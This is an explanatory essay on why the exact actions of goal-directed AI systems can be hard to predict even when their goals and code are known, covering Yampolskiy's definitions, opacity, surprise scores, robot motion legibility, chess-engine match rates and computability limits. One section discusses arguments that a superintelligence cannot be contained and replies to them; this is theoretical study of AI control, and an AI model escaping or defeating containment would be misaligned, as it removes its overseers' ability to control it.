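# Predicting the Specific Actions of Goal-Directed AI Systems, and Why It Differs from Explaining Them

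## Predicting an action and explaining it

A goal-directed AI system is a program that chooses its actions to achieve a goal, such as winning a chess game, delivering a parcel or writing working software. People who build, test or regulate such systems want to know what a system will do next and why it did what it did. For most machines, anyone who can answer one of these questions can answer the other. With a capable AI system, an observer may know what the system is trying to achieve, and even how it works, and still be unable to predict its next action.

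A chess program is a convenient example because everyone agrees on what it is for. Its terminal goal, which it pursues for its own sake, is to win. (Saying that the program has a goal means only that its designers built it to pick moves that lead to wins.) Keeping the queen or crowding the enemy king matters only as a means, and a good program gives up its queen when that wins. An action is one concrete step, in this case one move. The policy is the rule by which the program chooses an action in each situation, and it may involve chance. For example, a program that tosses a coin to choose between opening with the king's pawn and the queen's pawn has a definite policy, but nobody can know in advance which pawn it will move. A trajectory is the whole run of moves and positions in one game. The outcome is the state of the world in which the trajectory ends, and it is harder to predict when described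 finely ("White gave mate on move 34 with a rook") than when described coarsely ("White won").

The same terms apply to other systems. For a program that repairs software, an action is a command it runs or a message it sends, and the trajectory is the full log of the session, including the computer's output.

### Yampolskiy's three definitions

In *Unpredictability of AI* (May 2019), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, defined unpredictability as people's inability to forecast "precisely and consistently" which steps a system will take to pursue its objectives, even when they know its terminal goals. His example is Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its developers did not know which move it would make on a given turn, only that it would try to win. To meet Yampolskiy's standard, a forecaster would have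 to name the exact move, not just "a rook move," and do so reliably rather than by one lucky guess. Forecasting that Deep Blue would win would not count, since that is an outcome.

Yampolskiy says explicitly that better-than-random statistical analysis remains possible and that his claim concerns a limit on how good it can get. A chess master who guesses half of a program's moves is therefore not a counterexample. His definition is somewhat vague because he doesn't specify how accurate a forecast must be to count as good enough. Read strictly, it still classes a system as unpredictable even if an observer predicts it correctly 99 times in 100. He adds a short proof that no person can predict a superintelligence (a system smarter than any person), but the definition does not depend on this proof and applies to weaker systems too.

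A month later, *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2019) defined the companion term unexplainability as the impossibility of explaining certain decisions in a way that is both fully accurate and comprehensible. Yampolskiy illustrated it with a lender's neural network, a program that computes its answers from many numerical weights set by training instead of from rules written by a programmer. The network uses a hundred facts about an applicant. If the lender reports all hundred together with the weights, the report is a copy of the network and doesn't help anyone understand the decision. If the lender names only the one or two facts that counted most, it leaves out others that also contributed, and the decision might have gone the other way on the top facts alone.

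A decision is incomprehensible if no human can completely understand any fully accurate explanation of it. The explanation may be too long to survey or too complex to follow. Yampolskiy notes that one could in principle rewrite any AI system as an enormous tree of "if" statements, which people could read without understanding.

Taken literally, these last two definitions are nearly equivalent. If no human can understand any accurate explanation of a decision, then no explanation of it is both accurate and comprehensible to humans, and the reverse is also true. They differ mostly in whose failure they describe. Unexplainability is about what the explainer can produce, and Yampolskiy extends it to cases where the listener is another AI, while incomprehensibility is only about what human listeners can understand.

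He says little about how unpredictability relates to the pair. In May he writes that it "is related but is not the same as" the other two. In June he repeats the point in a footnote and refers the reader to the May paper for details, but that paper has only the one sentence on the subject.

Yampolskiy gives the example of a superintelligent chess program that sacrifices its queen. He suggests the program could explain the sacrifice by showing that it forces checkmate in twelve moves. The explanation is accurate, and a patient player could check it line by line, so the decision is explainable and comprehensible. It may still have been unpredictable, because only spectators who could have found the mate unaided would have foreseen the sacrifice.

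### Opacity

Complaints about AI as a "black box" usually concern a different problem, which is that nobody can see how the system gets from its inputs to its outputs. The standard definition of this opacity comes from the philosopher Paul Humphreys. *Deep opacity and AI* (Müller, 2025) quotes his definition, under which a process is opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know "all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process", meaning the elements that bear on what one can know or justify about its result. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) discusses Humphreys's stronger version, essential opacity, in which the person's nature makes it impossible for them to know all of those elements.

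Opacity on this account is a relation between a person and a system, and Müller classifies cases by who lacks an explanation. If a bank declines to tell a customer why its software rejected an application, but its own staff could find out, he calls the opacity shallow. In standard opacity, the analysts do not know either, and in deep opacity, they could not find out even with their best efforts. Size is the first source of opacity in large machine-learning systems. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) argues that the quantity of training data and the number of weights and connections produce a degree of opacity that may be insurmountable in practice.

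Writers on opacity often include unpredictability in the word's meaning. In his abstract, Müller describes deep opacity as analysts being unable to know what the system "might do", and he cites Surden and Williams, who in 2016 applied "technological opacity" to behaviour that people find hard to understand or predict. That usage is unfortunate because it settles by definition a question that should be investigated, namely whether people fail to predict a system *because* they cannot see inside it. It is better to keep "opacity" for missing access or insight. Incomprehensibility is a different failure, in which people have the correct account but cannot follow it.

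### Four kinds of system

It is easy to find systems that are understood but not predictable, or predictable but not understood. Poor insight is therefore not the only cause of poor forecasts.

| | An observer can predict its actions | An observer cannot predict its actions |
|---|---|---|
| The observer knows how it works | Thermostat | Chess engine with published source code |
| The observer does not know how it works | Neural network that plays perfect tic-tac-toe | Language-model agent (often) |

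A thermostat set to 20 degrees might switch the heating on below 19.5 and off above 20.5. With that rule and a thermometer reading, we can both explain and predict everything the device does. Most of our intuitions about machines probably come from cases like this.

Yampolskiy uses tic-tac-toe as an example of an easy case in *On Controllability of AI* (2020). An engineer can verify a fixed tic-tac-toe program by reading its source code, and he calls such a program "in every sense fully controllable, explainable and safe". A neural network trained to play perfectly has a table of weights instead of readable rules, but an engineer can still predict its moves. The game has only 5,478 possible positions, so a computer can run the network on all of them in seconds and record each reply. If the network contains no randomness, the resulting list predicts every move it will make but doesn't explain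 why it makes them.

The goal sometimes supplies the reason for a move, as when the network blocks a line because otherwise it would lose. But all nine opening moves lead to a draw under perfect play, so an observer can predict which square the network will take first from the list, but not from knowing that it never loses.

Chess reverses the situation, because an engine's moves can be easier to explain than to predict. An engine of the older kind, written entirely by hand and with its code online, looks ahead through the legal moves and replies, scores the positions it reaches with a formula for things like material and king safety, and plays the move with the best score it can guarantee. A reader can learn this procedure in an evening and still be unable to predict the next move in a tense middlegame, because that would take working through millions of positions by hand. Chess is what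 theorists call a rich domain, one too complex for the players in question to play perfectly, and nobody can list the best move for every position as they can for tic-tac-toe.

The table's description of the engine as "explained" is firm for how the engine works, but less so for why it made a particular move, such as move 23. A fully accurate account of one move would be the whole search, which begins to resemble the giant tree of "if" statements that people can read but not understand. Predictability, like opacity, also depends on who the observer is and what equipment they have. A second computer running the same code with the same settings can predict the engine's moves very well.

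A language-model agent is a large neural network trained to produce text and connected to tools, so that its text can run commands, open web pages or send messages. Nobody can fully explain how its weights lead to a particular command. Its next action may also depend on a random draw and on files that the observer has not read. It therefore often falls in the bottom right cell, but not always. If a programmer asks such an agent to fix a failing test, it will very likely begin by running the test or opening the file, and an observer who has watched a few sessions can predict this.

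### Timing and scores

A prediction must be made before the action, but an explanation can be given afterwards, and accident inquiries routinely provide one months later. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which proposes a research field of that name, illustrates this with a delivery robot that fails to bring a parcel to its destination. The paper argues that the key question is whether anyone could have anticipated the failure, which a good explanation afterwards does not answer. The proposed field aims to predict results such as success and safety, rather than every step. The paper considers predicting every step impractical and perhaps undesirable, since people want AI systems to produce things they could not have produced themselves.

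Forecasts are also easier to score than explanations, because people disagree about what an explanation is. Müller observes that when a customer asks why a bank's system turned down an application, the customer wants a justification in terms of reasons and not only a chain of causes. An engineer who supplies the causes may think the job is done. A language model can also produce a human-sounding explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer, a problem that *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* mentions when it distinguishes its programme from explainable AI. Two people who disagree about what would explain a program's knight move can still agree on whether a forecast of that move was correct.

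The simplest score is the match rate, the share of situations in which the forecaster's first guess is the action the system takes. It discards much of the information in a forecast. Suppose two forecasters both expect a chess program to castle, but it moves a knight instead. One gave castling 90% and the knight move 5%, while the other gave them 40% and 35%. Both count equally as misses, although the second forecaster gave the knight move seven times the probability.

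Surprise is a finer measure. It takes the probability *p* that the forecaster gave to the action that actually happened and converts it into bits:

surprise = −log₂ *p*

An action the forecaster was certain of carries 0 bits, and one given 50% carries 1 bit. The knight move that had 5% carries 4.3 bits, and the one that had 35% carries 1.5. An action given 0% carries infinitely many bits, which is a good reason to avoid giving any action 0%. In a position with 32 legal moves, a forecaster who knows nothing and gives each move the same probability scores 5 bits every time. An average below 5 is better than random, which Yampolskiy's definition allows, though an average of 4.3 would be only slightly better.

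Predicting actions "precisely and consistently" is demanding because surprise adds up along a trajectory. An observer who is good at predicting the next action can still be very unlikely to predict the whole trajectory. A forecaster who gives 80% to every move the program goes on to make is doing excellent work, with about a third of a bit of surprise per move. Over a game in which the program makes 40 moves, however, the probability this forecaster gives to the full sequence is only 0.8^40, or roughly 1 in 7,500.

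Yampolskiy proposes a different measure, Bayesian surprise, which compares what an observer believes before and after seeing an action. If a program chooses which of two pawns to open with by tossing a fair coin, and the observer knows this, each opening carries 1 bit in the sense used above. But its Bayesian surprise about how the program works is zero, because the observer has learned nothing new about the program. The earlier measure is the relevant one for someone who needs to know the next action.

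None of these numbers depends on how confident people feel. *Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) developed a questionnaire on whether users feel able to predict a system and applied it in two studies of 200 people each. It found that explanations changed the feeling without changing how often users predicted correctly. Experimenters call this accuracy simulatability, meaning how well people can predict a system's outputs on new inputs after seeing an explanation.

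### Reaching for one of two cups

Roboticists have carefully defined what it means to expect an action from a known goal, because people working beside a robot arm need to know where it is going. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) argued in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* that predictability and legibility are different properties that often conflict. A motion is predictable if an observer who knows the goal would expect it, and legible if an observer can quickly and confidently infer the goal from it. Earlier work had often assumed that a robot moving as expected would also make its intentions clear. But the two inferences run in opposite directions. If I know that you want coffee, I can predict that you will pour beans into the grinder, and if I see you pouring the beans, I can infer that you want coffee.

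Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, turn this into mathematics by assuming that observers expect efficiency. A cost function C gives every path a number, in the simplest case its length, and the most predictable path to a goal is the one with the lowest cost. Costlier paths are not impossible in the observer's eyes, but their probability falls off exponentially:

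P(path | goal) ∝ exp(−C(path))

For legibility the observer applies Bayes' rule to the part of the motion seen so far:

P(goal | motion so far) ∝ P(motion so far | goal) × P(goal)

Two cups stand 10 centimetres apart, half a metre in front of a robot's hand, which starts on the line midway between them. The robot is going to take the right-hand cup, but the observer initially considers both cups equally likely. Cost is path length in centimetres, and for simplicity we count only the shortest way of finishing the reach to each cup. If the hand travels straight to the right-hand cup, the observer gives that cup a probability of only 73% at the halfway point. Anyone would expect the hand to take this straight path, but the first half of it is nearly as good a route to the other cup.

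If the hand instead swings out, passing 5 centimetres further to the right at the halfway point, the observer is then 94% sure of the right-hand cup. The detour lengthens the path by about a centimetre. For someone who knew the goal all along, the formula makes this path 38% as probable as the straight one, and so 1.4 bits more surprising. These figures come from the formula, not from an experiment. No single path is both the best at revealing the goal to the observer and the least surprising to someone who already knows it. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) still uses the same two-target case as its textbook illustration.

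Dragan and Srinivasa also found this conflict when they tested the idea on novice users. They found that exaggerating a motion somewhat beyond the expected path helps to convey the goal, but past a threshold it confuses people and lowers their confidence in what the robot is doing. In *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026) point out that jitter, abrupt replanning or an implausible recovery can violate expectations even when everyone can see what the robot is reaching for. They score predictability as the average log-probability per step of the completed motion, under the expectations of a person who knows the goal. This is the same as surprise in bits per action, except for the sign and the base of the logarithm.

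This work assumes the goal is known, as Yampolskiy's definition does, yet it treats prediction as an ordinary engineering target because someone watching a robot arm can find the most efficient path by eye. In chess, the equivalent is the best move, which the observer cannot find. Pagliarani and colleagues consider it restrictive to assume that robot and observer share a cost function. They suggest collecting the motions that people would themselves choose or endorse and fitting a model of expectations to those. That is sensible for an arm near a person's face, but a system that finds better actions than its observers would choose will keep departing from what they expect.

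The test for each obstacle to forecasting is therefore whether an observer who understood a complete and correct account of how the system works could predict its next action. A bank customer who has not been told about a simple lending rule could predict the bank's decision once someone explained the rule. An observer of the program that chooses its opening pawn by tossing a coin would know about the coin but still have to wait for it to land. A full account of how the chess engine works is already public, but its next move can still come as a surprise.

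## Arguments that exact prediction is impossible

People can read every line of a chess engine's code and still fail to predict its next move. There are two arguments that some failures of this kind are unavoidable. The first is that anyone who could predict all of the engine's moves could play as well as it does. The second relies on a proven result in the theory of computation, that no single method can work out in advance what every program will do. Both arguments are correct in a narrow form, but writers on AI sometimes draw much wider conclusions from them.

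### From a rejection letter to a proof

The argument from skill began as a problem for novelists, because an author who wants to show exactly what a superhumanly intelligent character does has to think of it first. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge had in mind a sequel to his story "Bookworm, Run!" about the first human with amplified intelligence, but he never wrote it. When he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell replied, "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge recounts this in his book *True Names and Other Dangers*, and the wiki entry *Vinge law* reprints the passage. He advised writers to keep superhuman characters offstage, or to show them as children or in disguise.

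Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, rephrased this as Vinge's law, that characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors. He also listed ways to cheat. An author can plant a useful tool in an earlier chapter, pick only puzzles that the character can solve, or declare that a clever-sounding plan works. The novelist Larry Niven added that an author can spend months on a puzzle that the character then solves in seconds. Someone forecasting a real system can't choose its puzzles or decide which of its plans succeed, and rarely has months to spare.

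Vinge's principle applies the same idea to real agents. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an entry on a website of explanatory articles, states that in domains too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. If you knew where Deep Blue would move on every turn, you could make those moves yourself and play at least as well as it does. So a programmer who wants a superhuman chess program must give up predicting its exact moves, at least "without machine aid", but may still grow more confident that it will win. Arbital calls this combination Vingean uncertainty.

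Yampolskiy gives a proof by contradiction that no person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. If a person could, that person could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person.

### Premises behind the proof

The proof is only a few lines long, and it needs several premises that Yampolskiy doesn't state. Written out in full, it looks like this:

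1. For every situation that comes up in some domain, the observer can name the action the system would take.
2. The observer does this unaided, without a computer or a copy of the system.
3. Each prediction is ready before the action is due.
4. The observer can carry out every action it can name.
5. The system is "smarter" in the sense that it gets better results in that domain than the observer can get unaided.

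If the first four assumptions are true, the observer can do whatever the system would do and get the same results, which contradicts the fifth. So if the last four are true, the first is false, which means the observer will get at least one action wrong.

An observer with a copy of the chess engine on a laptop can predict the engine's next move by entering the position and reading off the result. Arbital's wording excludes this case, but Yampolskiy's proof refers only to "a person" and doesn't mention tools. The case does little to weaken the underlying idea, because someone with the laptop can also play as well as the engine. The argument shows that whatever predicts all of the engine's moves must contain at least as much chess skill as the engine, whether that skill is in a person's head or in a machine.

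A reader's comment under the Arbital entry raises the harder case of running Deep Blue's program by hand, on paper. This needs no machine, so only the time limit rules it out. Deep Blue examined more than 100 million positions a second, so a person working through one position a minute would need about two centuries to get through one second of its search. The commenter concedes that this is unfeasible, but wonders whether Deep Blue is then smarter than us or merely faster. I don't think the distinction matters much for prediction, since a forecast that arrives two centuries late is useless either way. But the example does show that much of the "skill" in this argument can be plain speed.

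The argument assumes that anyone who can predict an action can also carry it out. This premise is easy to overlook in chess, where anyone can move a piece, but it fails in some other domains. A gymnastics coach may know exactly which somersault an athlete will do next without being able to do it, so the athlete's superior ability doesn't prevent the prediction. Similarly, a factory robot's operators can know the exact path along which it will lift half a tonne, even though they couldn't lift that weight themselves.

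The argument also requires "smarter" to mean better at the task in question. It doesn't apply to a superintelligence playing tic-tac-toe against a careful adult, since perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. The superintelligence's moves may still be hard to predict, because an observer who can play perfectly still doesn't know which of the nine opening squares it will take. Perfect prediction therefore implies equal skill, but equal skill doesn't guarantee even good prediction. A system can also be surprising without being more skilled. Yampolskiy quotes a passage from Arbital on AI systems that search a part of the option space that people handle badly. Such a system could be less competent than a person overall and still do things that nobody expected.

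*Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI* tries to strengthen the proof. It argues that acting well in a complex environment requires a good model of that environment, so more intelligent agents have better models. An agent with a worse model could predict a more intelligent agent's actions only by reproducing the better model, which the essay considers a contradiction. But a forecaster only needs the parts of the better model that change what the system does. A patient who knows far less medicine than her doctor can still predict that he will prescribe antibiotics for a bacterial infection. The essay also considers a less intelligent predictor that makes up for its worse model with a faster or simpler algorithm. It replies that this is implausible in practice, because training has probably removed more of the inefficiencies in more intelligent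 agents. That may be right, but the argument then depends on a guess about how AI systems develop, so it isn't a proof.

Understanding how the system works doesn't get around the argument. If an explanation were good enough to let an observer name every move unaided and on time, it would also have taught her to play at the engine's level. (Researchers have tried something more modest by teaching grandmasters concepts drawn from the chess program AlphaZero.)

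### How many mistakes the argument guarantees

The first premise requires predicting every action, and the published version of Yampolskiy's paper has "All Actions" in its title. The proof therefore does not rule out an observer who predicts most actions. Neither Arbital nor Yampolskiy works out how accurate such an observer could be. The following derivation is not from their work, but it needs only one more step than the original argument.

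Suppose a strong player and a weaker player each play many games against the same opponent, scoring 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss. Their average scores differ by D. Each game lasts T moves. When the weaker player tries to guess the strong player's moves, he or she gets a fraction e of them wrong on average.

Now the weaker player stops thinking for itself and plays whatever it guesses the strong player would play. Until the first wrong guess, its game is identical to the strong player's game. If it never guesses wrong, it gets the same score. If it does guess wrong, the mistake can cost at most one point, since that is the most that a game is worth. The imitator's average score is therefore below the strong player's by no more than the probability of at least one wrong guess in a game. That probability is at most the sum of the chances of a wrong guess on each move, which is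 T × e. If we assume that the weaker player already plays as well as it can, imitation cannot improve its score, and so

D ≤ P(at least one wrong guess in a game) ≤ T × e, which gives e ≥ D/T.

Suppose D = 0.9 and T = 40. This value of D represents an enormous gap in strength. Under Elo, the standard chess rating system, the difference between two players' ratings determines their expected scores. A world champion rated 2800 should score about 95% against an opponent rated 2300, and a club player rated 1800 should score about 5% against the same opponent. By the bound, the club player must guess wrong on at least 0.9/40 = 2.25% of the champion's moves, or about one move a game. The argument from skill doesn't rule out the club player guessing the other 39 correctly.

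The middle term in the inequality is stricter, because it requires at least 90% of games to contain a wrong guess. The club player can therefore predict at most one game in ten from start to finish. This makes the argument strong against claims to predict whole trajectories but weak against claims to predict most actions. The 2.25% error rate is also a minimum, which applies only if the wrong guesses are spread out so that hardly any game has two. If every move had the same independent chance of a wrong guess, the rate would have to be about 5.6% for 90% of games to contain one.

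Ross and Bagnell proved a similar bound in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010) for a program that learns to copy an expert. They let each step have a loss between 0 and 1, so a task of T steps can have a total loss of up to T. They showed that a program with error rate ε loses at most T²ε more than the expert. A chess game has a single result worth at most 1, so dividing their bound by T gives the one above. Here we use the bound in reverse, starting from a known loss to find the smallest possible error rate.

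The guarantee gets weaker as tasks get longer. For a software agent that takes 1,000 steps, a gap of 0.9 in the success rate guarantees only that the error rate is at least 0.09%, or about one wrong guess in 1,100 steps.

### How often people and engines choose the same move

Real observers do far worse than this minimum. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist and chess International Master, compares human moves with engine moves, partly to test accusations of cheating. *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (Regan and Haworth, 2011) used the engine Rybka 3 to analyse tournament games between players of nearly equal rating. The study excluded the first eight turns of each game, repeated positions, and positions in which one side was more than three pawns ahead. In games from 2006 to 2009, players chose the engine's top-rated move about half the time.

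| Players' Elo rating | Moves that match the engine's first choice |
|---|---|
| 2700 | 56.3% |
| 2500 | 53.1% |
| 2300 | 50.3% |
| 2100 | 47.7% |
| 1900 | 45.0% |

To analyse so many games, Regan and Haworth stopped the engine at a fairly shallow search depth, where they estimated its rating at 2650 to 2700. The players in the top row were about as strong as that, so the argument from skill doesn't imply that any guesses about their moves must be wrong. Yet their moves differed from the engine's 44% of the time, compared with 55% for players rated 800 points lower. Taken at face value, these figures mean that a large gap in skill raises the miss rate by only 11 percentage points.

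The figures are an imperfect measure of prediction because the players were trying to win, not to guess what Rybka would do. Someone who had studied Rybka's habits would probably guess somewhat better than by naming her own preferred move. I doubt this would close most of the gap. Many misses seem to occur because chess positions often contain several moves of nearly equal value. Regan and Haworth's model starts from this observation. If the five best moves are almost equally good and the sixth is much worse, each of the five should have a probability of around 20%. Choosing a different one of the five from the engine is hardly worse, so such a miss is little evidence about a player's skill.

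How often a player's moves match a chess engine's depends a great deal on the position. Regan's website, *Measuring Fidelity to a Computer Agent*, explains that strong players are much more likely to find a move that stands out clearly from the alternatives, and that a match on such a move is weak evidence of cheating. Regan thinks Grandmaster Mamedyarov misunderstood this point when he mentioned the engine Rybka in a letter of protest at a 2009 tournament. In the 1970 match between the Soviet Union and the Rest of the World, decades before Rybka existed, Bent Larsen chose the same move as Rybka on 84 of 120 eligible moves (70%), according to the *“Fidelity” Website FAQ* at Chess Daily News. The count includes his famous 17-move loss to Boris Spassky.

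Being the stronger player doesn't make it easy to predict a weaker one either. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) tested how often the neural-network chess engine Leela picks the move that amateurs played. The best version matched 46% of the moves, and a version rated 2700 matched 40% whether the humans were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900. These results suggest that greater strength isn't enough to predict weaker players well, because Leela was choosing good moves rather than likely ones. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026) describes the Maia project, which instead trained engines to predict human moves at particular skill levels.

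An average also hides which moves the observer gets wrong. The same paper on limited cheating cites evidence that a few well-timed engine moves can have a disproportionate effect on results. The D/T bound is tight in this situation, where the club player guesses 39 ordinary moves correctly and misses the one that wins. *Chess Signatures of Play* (Turk and Polson, 2026) points out that the match statistic in the world chess federation's detection system, which is based on Regan's work, does not depend on the order of moves within a game. In the paper's simulations, cheats took engine help in the hardest positions while keeping all their averages at honest levels, and this statistic could not distinguish them from honest players. Similarly, a forecaster who matches 98% of moves may be missing the ones that decide the game.

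### Programs that no general method can predict

Alan Turing wrote in 1950 that machines often took him by surprise, largely because he did not do enough calculation to know what to expect. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) opens with this remark and argues that no amount of calculation would be enough to predict a superintelligence. The argument relies on a theorem Turing proved in the 1930s.

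Some programs finish and others run forever, for example because they are stuck in a loop. The halting problem is to find one method that takes the text of any program, together with its input, and always determines correctly whether the program will finish. Turing showed that no such method exists. If one did, we could write a contrary program that reads a program's text and uses the method to predict whether that program finishes when given its own text as input. The contrary program then loops forever if the method predicts that the other program finishes, and stops if the method predicts that it runs forever. When the contrary program is given its own text, it does the opposite of what the method predicts it will do, so the method is wrong about at least one program.

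In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to every non-trivial property of what programs compute, meaning any property that some programs have and others don't. For example, no general method can decide whether a program will ever print "checkmate". Such a method would let us decide whether any program finishes, which is impossible, because we could add a line at the end that prints "checkmate" and check whether it ever prints. Alfonseca and colleagues state Rice's theorem for any non-trivial property of a program, which is slightly too broad. The theorem covers a program's behaviour but not its text, and anyone can check whether a program has more than 1,000 lines.

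Alfonseca and colleagues argue that no procedure can decide, for every program and input, whether running the program on that input will harm humans. They describe a program that first runs an arbitrary program T in isolation and then, if T finishes, harms humans. This program causes harm if and only if T finishes, so a procedure that could always predict harm would also solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. To apply this to superintelligence, they assume that such a system can simulate any program and that its input, the state of the world, can contain any program's input. They conclude that no algorithm can solve the problem of containing a superintelligence in every case.

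The theorem is correct, but it applies only to methods that have to work for all programs. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) points out that a program which prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is perfectly predictable. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Peter Kuhn and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program will behave like a calculator, but engineers still build reliable calculators. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014), a paper on military robots, states that any attempted solution to the halting problem fails on infinitely many cases, but that nothing rules out a method that gives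 correct answers for some.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this. They say that formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, works only for very restricted programs such as those used in train scheduling, whereas a superintelligence would have powerful sensors and take in the whole state of the world. CSER replies that engineers could design an AI that never runs arbitrary programs. That restriction would rule out a common use of today's language-model agents, which routinely write and run code. But being able to run any program is different from having one's next action depend on an undecidable question. As Turing observed, a person with pencil and paper can also simulate any program, and CSER remarks that we hardly call people unpredictable in principle for that reason.

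### One program with a deadline

Undecidability disappears once a program has to act by a certain time. If an engine has 60 seconds per move, an observer with the code, the settings and the position can find out its move by running it for 60 seconds. This method always finishes and gives the right answer.

Alfonseca and colleagues give an example of how size limits change the problem. A busy beaver is the simple abstract computer (a Turing machine) that writes the most symbols before stopping, among all machines of its size. No general method can identify busy beavers of every size. They stress that this doesn't make the problem undecidable for any particular size, but that the methods have to become more complex without limit as the machines grow. In 2021 the five-state case was still open. The record holder wrote 4,098 symbols in 47,176,870 steps, and attempts to analyze about 40 other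 machines had failed. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge proved that the record holder was the winner, so the five-state case was extremely difficult but not impossible to solve.

No general method can predict what programs with a time limit will do using substantially less work than the programs themselves do. This follows from the time hierarchy theorem, proved by Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns in 1965, which says roughly that computers can solve more problems when given substantially more time. For example, some yes-or-no problems take at most about n³ steps on inputs of length n but cannot be solved by any program in n² steps. The proof adapts Turing's argument about the halting problem by adding a time limit. Suppose a method could predict in n² steps what any program of length n will answer within n³ steps when given its own text. Another program could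 run that method on itself and give the opposite answer with plenty of time left, so the prediction would be wrong. As with the halting problem, the theorem shows that any given shortcut fails on some programs, but it doesn't identify which ones. It also concerns how the work grows for very large inputs, so it doesn't establish anything about predicting one engine in one position.

Some programs that appear to need brute force have shortcuts. A game-playing engine that looks four half-moves ahead, with 30 legal moves at each turn, has 810,000 final positions to evaluate. Alpha-beta pruning skips lines that cannot affect the decision and, in the best case, finds the same move after evaluating only 1,799 of those positions.

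Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that the halting problem doesn't rule out predicting individual systems, so they offer another argument for those. They claim that no intelligent system can know for certain how its own deliberation will turn out before it deliberates. If a simple algorithm could predict whether a system's behaviour would be safe, a sufficiently intelligent system could run that algorithm on itself and learn the result early. They conclude that no such algorithm exists. The first premise seems too strong to me if it is supposed to cover coarse results. Before deciding what to have for dinner, I can already be very confident that I won't decide to poison the guests. Their argument also requires the predictor to be simpler than the system. They grant that an outside observer with enough knowledge of the mechanism might predict the system using more computation, so the argument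 doesn't rule out prediction by an observer who has a copy of the system.

But a copy running on identical hardware produces its prediction only at the moment the original acts. A computer twice as fast gives 30 seconds' notice of a move that takes a minute. The copy also needs the same input as the original. The observer with the laptop can predict the engine's next move because she can see the board, but the move after that depends on a reply the opponent hasn't made yet. If the opponent always has 30 legal replies, she would need 30 runs to cover the engine's second move and 900 to cover its third. For an agent that handles email, the next input may be a message nobody has written yet, and she can't list every possible message.

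These arguments apply even when the code is fully visible, because the imagined halting method and the procedure that looks for harm both receive the program's complete text.

### Predicting at a coarser grain

The physicist and software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram claims that some systems are computationally irreducible, meaning that nobody can find out their state after a million steps with much less work than going through every step. Yampolskiy cites the idea as showing that people cannot predict the complex behaviour of programs without running them. For most systems, though, irreducibility is an unproven hypothesis. Even where it is true, a faster computer can go through the steps sooner.

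Wolfram's main examples are cellular automata. In the simplest kind, each cell in a row is black or white, and all the cells update at once. A cell's next colour depends on its own colour and the colours of its two neighbours. A rule sets the next colour for each of the eight possible combinations, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Some rules quickly lead to a fixed or repeating pattern, while others produce what looks like noise. Based on computer experiments, Wolfram hypothesized that most of the complex rules are irreducible.

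Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, asked whether one could predict such a system by giving up some of the detail. They grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, replaced each block with a single cell, and looked for a rule that the coarser row obeys exactly. One example is rule 146, which produces seemingly random patterns. They grouped its cells in threes and called a block black only if all three cells were black. Three steps of rule 146 then correspond to one step of rule 128 on the blocks. Under rule 128, a block stays black only if it and both of its neighbours are black.

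This works because, under rule 146, three black cells in a row can arise only where there were five black cells in a row one step earlier. A solid block of three must therefore have come from nine black cells, or three solid blocks, three steps earlier. As a result, a stretch of black blocks loses one block at each end per coarse step. Ten blocks will shrink to two after four coarse steps (12 steps of the original rule) and to none after five. An observer who only needs to know about whole blocks can predict this by subtraction, without running the simulation.

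Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse descriptions of this kind for 240 of the 256 rules. However, nobody has proved that rule 146 is irreducible. The only one of the 256 rules they knew to have been proved irreducible was rule 110, which can carry out any computation that a computer can. Rule 110 also has a predictable coarse description, but they admit that it is trivial. It marks every block of five cells that reads white, black, white, black, white, a pattern that can be present at the start but that the rule never produces. The coarse row is therefore blank after one step and stays blank. This predicts only that a pattern the rule cannot produce will not appear, much like predicting that a chess engine will not make an illegal move.

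To show that more informative cases are possible, they combined rules 110 and 128 into a single system in which each cell carries one symbol for each rule. The combined system is irreducible because it contains rule 110, but the symbol for rule 128 is easy to predict on its own. This is a counterexample to the idea that irreducible systems are unpredictable at every level, though a rather artificial one, since the system is effectively two unrelated systems side by side. Their longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, argues that the probability of finding some coarse description approaches 1 as the blocks get larger.

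That description may not answer a question anyone cares about. Israeli and Goldenfeld found theirs by searching through possible ways of grouping cells, which was feasible because each rule fits in a table of eight entries. Nobody can search a chess engine that way, though its developers do trust one coarse description of it, which is that it usually wins.

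## Predicting the result without the moves

An observer who can't guess a chess engine's next move can still be almost certain that it will beat a club player. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* describes this state of mind, which Eliezer Yudkowsky had called a "weird balance" in the October 2008 blog post *Expected Creative Surprises*.

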